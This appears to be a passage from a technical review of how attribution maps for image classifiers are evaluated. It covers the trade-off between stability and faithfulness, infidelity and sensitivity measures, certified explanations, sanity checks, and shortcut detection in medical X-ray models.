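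These averages combine tumour types with very different results. For meningioma, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 with CGC, while insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Since the overall deletion score got worse, deletion must have worsened for at least one of the other types.

The scores conflict most for pituitary tumours. The ordinary network classified 95% of them correctly, but the highest-scored pixel lay on the tumour in only 7% of cases, and 3% of the attribution fell inside the outline. A radiologist would probably reject these maps, yet they had the best deletion score (0.07) and IROF score (0.91) of the three tumour types.

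One explanation is that the network didn't rely on the tumour. Earlier research found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other information, including the anatomy and the choice of slice. A pituitary tumour grows at the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy might reveal its type. In that case, maps that mark something other than the tumour could be accurate.

But the insertion score for the same maps was only 0.43, so the network's confidence stayed low until much of the scan was restored. The network may stop predicting "pituitary" whenever part of the scan is missing, in which case even a random map would get a good deletion score. Deleting pixels in random order would help to test this.

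The experiment also compares maps of two different networks. CGC may have changed what the network relied on, how it responds to missing pixels, or both. The penalty targets a kind of stability, but Akter and colleagues only illustrate that stability with examples and don't measure it, so their study cannot show how all three properties changed together.

### Rankings on transformers and convolutional networks

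*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that covers all three properties on more networks than the 2025 study, but with different measures. It tested 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. One network was ResNet-50, a conventional convolutional network, and the other seven were transformers of various designs, some combined with convolutions.

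For stability they used Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map over a few slightly altered copies of the image (here three). A lower value is better but, unlike a certificate, guarantees nothing. One of their faithfulness measures, the faithfulness estimate, is the correlation between the scores of groups of pixels and the drop in confidence when those pixels are replaced. The table gives the results for four methods.

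| Network | Method | Pointing Game | Max-Sensitivity | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.273 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.189 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.82 | 0.327 | 0.170 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.013 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 17.176 | 0.015 |
| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.089 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention Rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | −0.120 |

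Attention Rollout traces a transformer's attention weights through its layers to show which image patches feed into the answer. It was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its Pointing Game score of 0.64 was barely above the 0.61 for a random point. Its maps were nearly flat, much like those of the plain gradient at the final layer of ResNet-18. In this case the problem also showed in the faithfulness estimate, which was lower for Attention Rollout than for any other method on this network.

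Grad-CAM++ did well on all three measures on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 it was the least stable method and localized worse than a random point. Nishankar and colleagues attribute both failures to its formula, which divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch interacts with every other. A few photographs account for most of its average instability score of 17.176. In a second run on 100 photographs, the median was 2.03 and the maximum was 523.

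Grad-CAM's stability on the same transformer depended heavily on the implementation. Its average Max-Sensitivity was 1.94 in the main experiment but 0.27 in the second run, which used a different implementation. Some of the apparent disagreement between its stability and localization may therefore come from the implementation rather than the method.

The ranking of the methods on the Pointing Game also changed from network to network. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and one of the EfficientViT transformers it was only 0.17. A method that does well on the 2025 study's four convolutional networks and one transformer may therefore do badly on a hospital's network.

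Even two measures of localization ranked different methods first. On the transformer Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on the Pointing Game, which counted any point inside a box around the object as a hit. But only 51% of its attribution lay inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map. By this stricter measure, VarGrad, which records how much the gradient varies under noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

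Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which changes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in confidence with the sum of the changed pixels' scores. They found no significant difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$). Each set contained only 224 of the 50,176 pixels, so changing it probably had little effect. Each image also had only 20 sets, and correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$. The spread between images was about 0.22 to 0.25, so the correlation for a single image was probably mostly noise.

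They also took the absolute value of every attribution score, which treated pixels counting against a class the same as pixels counting towards it. This may have weakened both faithfulness measures for methods whose scores can be negative. When such a measure disagrees with a localization score, the most likely reason is that it measured faithfulness badly, so the disagreement doesn't show that faithfulness and localization conflict.

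### Agreement between similar measures

Measures of the same property can disagree as much as measures of different ones. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods using 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity (how concise a map is). It left out localization because that requires annotated regions. On images, Occlusion ranked second by faithfulness correlation but sixteenth by pixel flipping, a form of deletion. Whether Integrated Gradients counts as robust also depends on the measure. It ranked first on two of the six robustness measures and between eleventh and thirteenth on the other four, and in the 2025 study it had almost no certified pixels at the input layer.

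For four of the methods, including Occlusion, the measures agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. They may still have agreed moderately in the other cases, since a test based on so few measures can easily miss moderate agreement.

Klein and colleagues also disagree with the 2025 study by Anani and colleagues about LRP. Klein and colleagues ranked it eleventh on deletion and fourteenth on insertion, whereas in the 2025 study it was one of the two best methods on the deletion test at the input layer. Klein and colleagues attribute the low ranks to LRP marking very few pixels and so missing important ones. But their averages also include a transformer, where LRP needs a different rule and no longer satisfies its conservation principle, while Anani and colleagues left LRP out for their transformer. The two studies also used different LRP rules for the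 convolutional networks, so the conflict may partly be between different versions of LRP.

A more recent comparison, *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026), found similarly large differences between 20 measures. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, did well on both faithfulness and robustness in the study by Klein and colleagues, but on the cancer data it did well mainly on robustness.

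The three complexity measures used by Klein and colleagues agreed almost perfectly. On images, they all ranked LRP first and Expected Gradients last. Yet Klein and colleagues distrust the result, because the measures rated Grad-CAM and similar methods as complex even though the maps from those methods look more focused. All three measures treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the high scores form one compact region or are scattered. They agree because they all assume that this arrangement doesn't matter, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption is right.

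Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) showed the same problem for robustness in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They included three dummy maps, one of which was a fixed blob in the centre, much like the disc that gets a perfect %certified. Max-Sensitivity and a version that uses the average change instead of the largest ranked the methods almost identically on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.91 and 1.0 on two networks. Both ranked the blob first, so using both gives no extra protection against an uninformative map.

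Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation between measures of different properties. But they ranked only nine methods and three dummy maps, and they corrected for comparing many pairs of measures, so a correlation had to be roughly 0.7 or higher to count as significant. The result rules out using one kind of measure as a substitute for another, but the different kinds could still be moderately correlated.

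Pooling results across datasets and models can also hide agreement between scores. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests how well a simple predictor built from the explanations reproduces the model's output. The correlation between this measure and infidelity was 0.120 across all datasets and models, but 0.433 within a single dataset, model and data split. A hospital choosing an explanation method for one network on one task needs the comparison within a single setting.

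Faithfulness measures often agree when they work in similar ways. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found strong correlations among five such measures, while infidelity and monotonicity were unrelated to the others. Several faithfulness measures remove parts of the input, so they can all be wrong in the same direction if the model handles the gaps poorly.

Agreement is more informative when the measures have different weaknesses, as with the stability of RISE. In the study by Nishankar and colleagues, RISE had the best average rank on Max-Sensitivity. That might only reflect its very evenly spread maps, in which changes can look small. But %certified depends only on the order of the pixels, which should be easier to disturb when scores are evenly spread, and RISE still had the most certified pixels at the input layer in the 2025 study. Together, the two results are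 good evidence that RISE is stable, but it did poorly on localization with ResNet-50, where it tied for last place on the Pointing Game.

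## Whether a stable explanation can also be faithful

A map that shows the same disc for every input is perfectly stable. It is harder for a map to be both stable and faithful, because a faithful map has to change wherever the network's behaviour changes sharply.

The function $f(x) = |x|$ shows the conflict with a single feature, for which the gradient map is just the slope. The slope is 1 at $x = 0.1$ and −1 at $x = -0.1$. SmoothGrad instead averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, a copy of $x = 0.1$ stays positive, where the slope is 1, with probability $\Phi(0.2)$. Otherwise it becomes negative, where the slope is −1. The average is

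$$\Phi(0.2) - \big(1 - \Phi(0.2)\big) = 2\Phi(0.2) - 1 \approx 0.16$$

At $x = -0.1$ the average is −0.16, so the smoothed map changes by only 0.32 between the two points, while the true slope changes by 2. But the smoothed map misses the true slope by 0.84 at both points, and a small increase in $x$ changes the output about six times as much as the map predicts. The same tradeoff applies to any map. If a map is within $e$ of the true slope at both points, its two values must differ by at least $2 - 2e$, which is exactly 0.32 when $e = 0.84$.

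One can reply that 0.16 correctly describes the neighbourhood. Averaging a function's slope over nearby points gives the slope of the averaged function, so 0.16 is the exact slope of a smoothed version of $|x|$. The true slope of 1 also predicts the effect of larger changes poorly. Lowering $x$ from 0.1 to −0.4 raises the output by 0.3, but a slope of 1 predicts a fall of 0.5. A pathologist could reasonably want to know either what would change the network's answer on this slide or what the network generally responds to in slides like it.

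*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the measure of faithfulness as a choice that someone has to make and justify. A measure must specify which inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison and how to combine the results. The paper's example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for generating the notices that tell people why they were refused credit. The paper argues that the choice can be based on the form of the explanation, the rules about what a notice must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it.

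### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the two aims into measures that make this choice explicit. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the map for input $x$, and let $I$ be a random change that is subtracted from the input. If the scores are faithful, they should predict how far the output falls. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

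$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^T\Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For stability they introduced maximum sensitivity, which Nishankar and colleagues also used. With $r$ as the largest allowed change to the input, it is

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

Lower values are better for both. Infidelity depends on the choice of $I$, much as a deletion score depends on the baseline. The table gives the infidelity of three possible scores for $|x|$ at $x = 0.1$, when $I$ is Gaussian.

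| Score for the feature | Small changes (standard deviation 0.02) | Large changes (standard deviation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true slope) | Almost 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.16 (SmoothGrad) | 0.00028 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.00040 | 0.19 |

The true slope is best for small changes and worst for large ones, where a score of 0.16 gives the lowest possible infidelity. Yeh and colleagues derive a formula for the map with the lowest infidelity, and for Gaussian changes it equals the gradient averaged over the same noise. No map can therefore do better than SmoothGrad on an infidelity test that uses SmoothGrad's own noise, just as none can do better than Integrated Gradients on a deletion test that uses a linear model and Integrated Gradients' own baseline. But for the large changes here, a score of zero does almost as well as 0.16, because no single slope describes $|x|$ over such a wide range.

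### When smoothing improves both

Averaging works much better for another function that Yeh and colleagues describe, which has two features, $a$ and $b$. With $a$ fixed at 20, the output is flat as $b$ rises from 11 to 12, climbs by 1 as $b$ rises from 12 to 13, and keeps alternating in this way. At $b = 11.9$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, as if $b$ had no effect, and at $b = 12.1$ it is $(0, 1)$. Yet raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient averaged over a very wide area is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts a rise of 2 and hardly changes from point to point. Averaging removes the steps but keeps the overall trend, whereas in $|x|$ the two slopes cancel out.

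Yeh and colleagues prove two general results about smoothed maps. The maximum sensitivity of a smoothed map is never higher than the average maximum sensitivity of the original maps nearby. For infidelity, they show that

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the smoothed map and $k$ sets the weight of each nearby point $z$. The constant $C_1$ is small if the model reacts to the changes $I$ in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood while the original maps vary a lot. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if the errors of the nearby maps tend to cancel out. The result guarantees an improvement over the neighbourhood's average infidelity only if the fraction is below 1. The theorem allows $C_1$ to be as large as $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the denominator is already zero at $C_1 = 1/4$, so the bound is meaningful only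 below that. For $|x|$ with small changes, $C_1$ is close to 1, because the true slopes vary exactly as much as the model's reactions do. The theorem doesn't apply, and smoothing does indeed raise the infidelity there.

They tested smoothing on 50 images per setting, drawn from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Images and method | Maximum sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
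|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × pixel value | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × pixel value | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing worsened neither infidelity nor sensitivity, but it improved both greatly only on MNIST. On ImageNet, it made the maps about twice as stable and barely changed their infidelity. The ImageNet map with the lowest infidelity (0.04) came from a method that minimizes infidelity directly, but it also had the highest maximum sensitivity (1.33). When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. A moderate amount of smoothing can therefore improve both, but the amount has to be tuned for each network.

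Lower infidelity didn't necessarily make the maps more useful to people. In another experiment, each image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and another on the caption, and 16 people used the maps to judge which half a network relied on. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 47% to 50%, which is one more correct answer out of 32 and no better than guessing. The share was 88% with maps that minimized infidelity for the removal of a whole half, a change that directly tests which half a network relies on.

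Instability can still be a sign of unfaithfulness. Yeh and colleagues show that if a map changes much more than the model's reactions do, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting explanations of the same behaviour can coexist. Robustness can eliminate explanations that vary for no reason, but the argument assumes that robust explanations are generally faithful. Yeh and colleagues' reasoning also counts against a map that hardly changes while the model's reactions change a lot.

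### When robustness is free

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation is determined by the robustness of the model it explains. A robust model therefore gives robust explanations without any loss of faithfulness. If the model isn't robust, combining it with a smoothing kernel and explaining the result gives strictly more robust explanations. Tan and Tian argue that this smoothing can also make explanations less faithful, whatever the model. They prove that the trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures. They say they were the first to introduce the trade-off, but *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) had already concluded that making a map more robust reduces accuracy.

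A gradient map is automatically stable only where the model's slope changes slowly, so a "robust model" must here mean more than one with a stable output. For example, the output of $|x|$ never changes by more than the input does, but its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero.

Tan and Tian seem to contradict Yeh and colleagues, who found that smoothing can improve faithfulness, largely because they measure different things. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that, under common settings, Tan and Tian's measure amounts to the distance between the map and the gradient at that input. By this standard the plain gradient is perfect, so any smoothing that changes it must make it less faithful. Infidelity also covers larger changes to the input, so it can favour the same smoothed map on the same network.

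Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied a different kind of stability, whether the map would stay the same if the network had been trained on different data. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and found that smoothing made the networks' maps for the same photograph more alike. Their bound on this instability shrinks as the noise increases, while their bound on the distance from the unsmoothed map grows in proportion to $\sigma$. A growing upper bound doesn't prove that the error grows, but for the function $|x|$ at $x = 0.1$ the error does grow, from 0.32 at $\sigma = 0.1$ to 0.84 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for someone investigating why a network misclassified an image. They recommend more for a scientist who wants to learn about a disease, since a pattern that appears in only one of two equally good networks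 probably doesn't reflect the disease.

### Choosing the balance explicitly

SmoothGrad's trade-off depends on the noise level, and it isn't obvious how much faithfulness is lost at a given setting. In Property Optimized Explanations, a method by Tadesse and colleagues, the user instead sets the weights in a sum of losses, including one for distance from the gradient and one for differences between the maps of similar inputs. The method then searches for the maps that minimize this sum.

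The two points on $|x|$ show how this works. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the scores at 0.1 and −0.1, with weights $\lambda_F$ for faithfulness and $\lambda_R$ for robustness. The task is to minimize

$$\lambda_F\big[(E_1 - 1)^2 + (E_2 + 1)^2\big] + \lambda_R (E_1 - E_2)^2$$

and the solution is

$$E_1 = -E_2 = \frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F + 2\lambda_R}$$

The scores are 1 and −1 if only faithfulness counts, and 1/3 and −1/3 if faithfulness and robustness have equal weight. To get SmoothGrad's scores of 0.16 and −0.16, robustness must have about 2.7 times the weight of faithfulness. A SmoothGrad user makes the same choice without seeing the weighting.

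On real data the method must balance many inputs at once, because changing one map affects how well it matches neighbouring maps. Tadesse and colleagues do this with Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth function to noisy observations. Here the gradients are the observations and the maps are the smooth function. The two losses can both be zero only if the gradient is the same everywhere, meaning the model is linear.

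They also cite user studies in which the best balance depended on the task. People who audited a model for compliance did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, while people who predicted its behaviour in new cases did better with robust ones. A hospital may need both kinds, because its auditors and pathologists ask different questions. Choosing the weights doesn't establish whether the gradient is the right standard of faithfulness. The robustness loss is also an average over inputs, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that any individual map is robust.

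### Faithfulness and a certificate together

In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) claim both faithfulness and certified robustness for explanations of one kind of model, the random subspace ensemble. The ensemble runs a base classifier on many random subsets of the input, each containing $k$ of its $d$ features, and returns the label predicted most often. In the main experiments, the features are the words of a text. The default setting for text classification keeps 20% of the words in each subset and masks the rest.

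The score of word $i$ is the share of votes for the winning label $\hat y$ among the subsets $z$ that include the word, divided by the number of words:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\, \mathbb{P}\big(h(z) = \hat y \mid i \in z\big)$$

where $h$ is the base classifier. Apart from the constant, this is almost the RISE formula, with votes in place of probabilities. The difference is that RISE uses masked images to explain a network that normally sees whole ones, whereas the ensemble really does decide by voting on masked inputs. The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote. They also rank the words in the same order as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's added effect over all combinations of the other features. Since the votes already exist, the map takes only about 0.03 seconds more.

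Wang and Jia measured faithfulness by deleting the 10% of words with the highest scores and counting how often the ensemble changed its label.

| Texts | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 36.5% | 32.0% | 12.5% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 6.0% |
| AG News (news articles) | 17.5% | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| IMDb, after an attack on the wording | 98.0% | 84.5% | 28.0% |

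EnsembleSHAP did best in every row, but the comparison isn't even. Running the other two methods on the ensemble would have taken too much computation, so Wang and Jia ran them on the base classifier and then tested their maps on the ensemble. Some of the gap may come from explaining the wrong model. The deletion test itself is more trustworthy here than for most networks, because Wang and Jia had fine-tuned the base classifier on masked texts, so texts with missing words resembled its training data.

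The certificate covers a different attack from the one Anani and colleagues guard against. The attacker changes up to $T$ words to get a different label and tries to keep those words from standing out in the map. The certificate guarantees that a minimum number of the changed words will be among the $e$ highest-scored words. It can do so because a changed word affects only the votes of subsets that include it. If each subset contains 20% of the words, changing one word can change at most 20% of the votes. To win the vote for a new label, the attacker has to change the votes of subsets that contain the altered words, which raises those words' scores for the new label.

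So under this guarantee, the map must change when the label changes and point to the cause. This fits the objection of Kiourti and colleagues that robustness measures should account for changes in the model's output, and it avoids much of the conflict with faithfulness. Some of the conflict remains in the choice of $k$. Masking more words strengthens the certificate, but when Wang and Jia masked 90% of them, the deletion score fell because the ensemble's output hardly changed when important words were removed.

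The method applies only to ensembles of this kind, and Wang and Jia leave general models to future work. An appendix extends the method to images, for attacks that alter one patch. The certificate covers changes of any size, but only to a limited number of features. Camera noise slightly alters nearly every pixel of a slide, so the certificate would not cover the pathologist's second scan either.

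### Making the model smoother

The ensemble suggests a more general solution, which is to smooth the model and then explain the smoothed model faithfully. If we replace $|x|$ with its average under noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, the slope at 0.1 really is 0.16 and changes gradually, so the map is both stable and faithful. The drawback is that smoothing also changes the output, which is about 0.41 at $x = 0.1$ instead of 0.1, and never falls below about 0.40.

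SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the model in use if a hospital averages the network's scores over noisy copies of each slide and diagnoses from the average. If the hospital still diagnoses with the original network, the same map describes a model the hospital doesn't use. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of mismatch an "explanation gap". The paper traces grainy gradient maps to networks that sometimes rely on individual pixels, and proposes limiting that reliance in the network itself.

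How smooth the model needs to be depends on the size of the changes that matter. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient map then satisfies

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} \le L r, \qquad \text{INFD} \le \frac{L^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|I\|^4\big]$$

Both bounds shrink as $L$ gets smaller, so the two aims no longer conflict. But the infidelity bound grows with the fourth power of the length of the change. The certified radius in the 2025 study is 0.10, whereas deleting 5% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 colour image, with each colour value changing by 0.5, is a change of length about 43. A network could be smooth enough for a stable map at a distance of 0.10 and still be far from linear at a distance of 43. The gradient may then be stable but predict the effect of a deletion badly.

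Researchers can make a network smoother with adversarial training, which trains it on images altered to cause mistakes. On MNIST, this lowered the gradient map's maximum sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Smoothing the new network's maps as well lowered infidelity only slightly more, to 0.35. Part of the drop from adversarial training may be due to scale, because infidelity is a squared error that depends on the scale of the network's output. If the new network's output reacted 40% as strongly to every change, infidelity would fall by about the factor observed, without the map becoming any more accurate relative to those reactions.

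Other ways of making a model robust don't reliably make its explanations more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared several ways of training networks away from a planted shortcut. One made the predictions more robust when the shortcut changed, but lowered the fidelity score of the maps. The paper concludes that fidelity should be measured separately.

A smoother model removes the conflict between stability and faithfulness only if the task does not require sharp changes in output. When the right answer depends on a detail a few pixels wide, a network that responds only gradually to such details may miss it. The drop in accuracy that Cohen and colleagues found as they added noise shows how large this effect can be. To get the smoothed network's more stable maps, a hospital would have to accept its error rate. If that rate is too high, the hospital can keep the sharper network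 and accept that a faithful map will sometimes change a great deal between two scans of the same slide.

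## Failures that pass all three tests, and the checks that catch them

### A map drawn without the network

A misleading map can pass all three tests. We can construct one by extending the example of the object detector that localizes well without examining the classifier. Suppose a separately trained segmentation network scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to the object the classifier named, and we show the user the resulting map as the explanation.

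If the segmenter had learned from noisy photographs, it would draw much the same outline on nearly every noisy copy, so most pixels would get a certificate. Deleting the marked pixels would usually lower the classifier's confidence too, because most classifiers rely on the objects in a photograph.

The deletion test exposes this map only on photographs where the classifier relied on something else, and an average can hide those. Suppose the classifier recognizes 95 of 100 dogs by the animal and 5 by the grass around it. Removing the dog lowers the confidence from 1 to 0.1 in the 95 photographs but only to 0.9 in the other 5. The average after removal is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, while a faithful map might reach 0.10. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, but the map is wrong in the five cases where a faithful one would have revealed a problem.

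*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple check: replace the classifier's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. A random network can't recognize dogs, so a map that describes the network should change, but the segmenter's map for "dog" stays the same. The class has to stay fixed. If the software explained whatever class the random network output, the segmenter might search for a teapot instead, and its map would change even though it doesn't depend on the weights.

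Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized the layers one after another, starting from the output. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation still produced similar maps with the upper layers randomized. The check would also flag the flat gradient maps at the final layer of ResNet-18, because new weights would change the gradient's value but leave it equal at every position.

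Later papers disputed how much the check proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the test tasks rather than the attribution methods. Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that randomizing the upper layers tends to leave the strongest activations below them influential, so even a good map should keep some of its structure. They also found that uninformative, noise-like maps score well. These objections are convincing reasons not to rank methods by the check, because a method that drew random numbers would change its map every time and score near the top. They matter less for a map that doesn't change at all.

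Another approach is to build the map into the prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation "aligned" if the model constructs its prediction directly from it. Their PiNets compute a coefficient $\pi_i(x)$ for every pixel value $z_i$ and then simply add up the products:

$$\hat y = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, z_i$$

The coefficients are themselves the map, so replacing them with a segmenter's outline would change the prediction. But in a test on synthetic images of shapes, a version with an overly simple decoder classified accurately even though its coefficients identified the relevant shapes at about chance level.

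Even when coefficients look sensible, they don't show what determined their values. A PiNet could detect the hospital's marker on an X-ray and respond with large coefficients on the lung. The lung pixels' contributions would then add up exactly to the prediction, even though the marker had determined it. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that coefficients can depend on features other than the ones they highlight.

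### The right place for the wrong reason

An attribution map can show where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Suppose most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain when they get their X-ray. A network could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. An accurate map would still highlight the correct side, because the drain is there too. The map could be stable and lie inside the radiologist's outline, and deleting the highlighted pixels would remove the drain and lower the network's confidence. To the radiologist, the map would seem to confirm her diagnosis. But the network would miss collapsed lungs that nobody had treated yet, in patients who urgently need the diagnosis.

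In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that the user doesn't already suspect. They planted artefacts in image datasets to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested attribution maps, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training images that most influenced the model. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't.

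*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these explanations may be effective after all. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. But a radiologist might not notice a difference that such a comparison detects, and she usually has no shortcut-free version of her network to compare with.

Both of these studies are from 2022. A more recent experiment tests vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, took X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around the findings, and asked six models questions of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

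- The model answered correctly.
- The answer flipped when an image generator repainted the inside of the box without the finding.
- The answer stayed the same when the generator repainted everything outside the box.

The 3,940 surviving cases are unusual among medical benchmarks because there is experimental evidence that the model needed the marked region. The model answered directly in 1,880 of them and reasoned step by step first in the other 2,060. Xiong and colleagues turned each map into a box and measured its overlap with the expert's box (intersection over union, in per cent). The table gives averages over the six models for direct answers.

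| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

LRP and RISE, which had the best balance in the 2025 study, did poorly here. Gradient-weighted attention scored best of the eleven existing methods on two of the datasets, but apparently because it marked too much. Its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the expert's region on average, but that region filled only 8% to 39% of the boxes.

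Some of the low scores come from turning maps into boxes with one fixed threshold. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model, the average over all datasets rose from 13.2 to 26.4 for Integrated Gradients and from 20.4 to 25.8 for Occlusion. Their method, MedFocus, still scored higher, at 37.9. MedFocus blacks out anatomical regions such as the left lung or the heart, separately and in some combinations, and reports the region or combination whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. Its lead was largest on ImaGenome, perhaps partly because it took its list of regions from that dataset, and on VinDr-CXR it was barely better than Occlusion.

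Only 2.3% of the cases with direct answers passed the three checks for the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% passed for Lingshu-7B, a medical version of the same model. The cases that failed include wrong answers and probably some edits that left traces of the disease, so not all of them involved shortcuts. But the scores in the table cover only cases in which the model was right and demonstrably used the right region, and the maps still often missed that region.

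These checks would not rule out the network that detects the drain. Repainting the whole box would probably remove the drain along with the collapsed lung, so the answer would flip and the case would count as verified. To find out which one the network uses, one has to remove the drain while leaving the lung collapsed, and then do the reverse. If the answer changes only when the drain disappears, the network relies on the drain. This test works only if someone already suspects the drain. A hospital that suspects nothing in particular can still compare the network's error rates for different groups of patients, such as those who were treated before the X-ray and those who were not.

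### A feature that never appears in the test data

Separate edits can't reveal a network's response to a feature missing from every test image. Suppose a network also responds to a bright bar that a new scanner prints in the corner of its X-rays, but the test data includes no X-rays from that scanner.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a large class of safety checks must miss such a feature. The class covers anything one can calculate from the test inputs, their correct labels and the model's outputs. It includes accuracy, calibration (whether the model is right as often as its stated confidence implies) and conformal coverage (how often a set of candidate labels contains the right one). Their separation theorem concerns two models, $f$ and $f'$, and a measure of explanation fidelity $F$ between 0 and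 1. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and any $\gamma$ below one half, there are two models and two collections of data, one for testing and one from deployment, such that

- every check in the class gives the same result for both models on the test data,
- $F(f) = 1$ but $F(f') \le 1 - \beta$,
- and $f'$ is less accurate than $f$ in deployment by at least $\gamma$.

The proof constructs such a pair. Let $v$ be the brightness of the bar, which is 0 on every test image and 1 on images from the new scanner. If $s(x)$ is the score that $f$ computes, give $f'$ the score

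$$s'(x) = s(x) + W v(x)$$

On the test data $v$ is always 0, so the two scores are identical and no calculation based on them can distinguish the models. But the gradient with respect to $v$ is 0 for $f$ and $W$ for $f'$, which is the difference $F$ measures. On images from the new scanner, the scores from $f'$ shift by $W$ and predictions flip. In a numerical example with $W = 8$, the two models made identical predictions on the test data, but in deployment one was 82% accurate and the other 41%.

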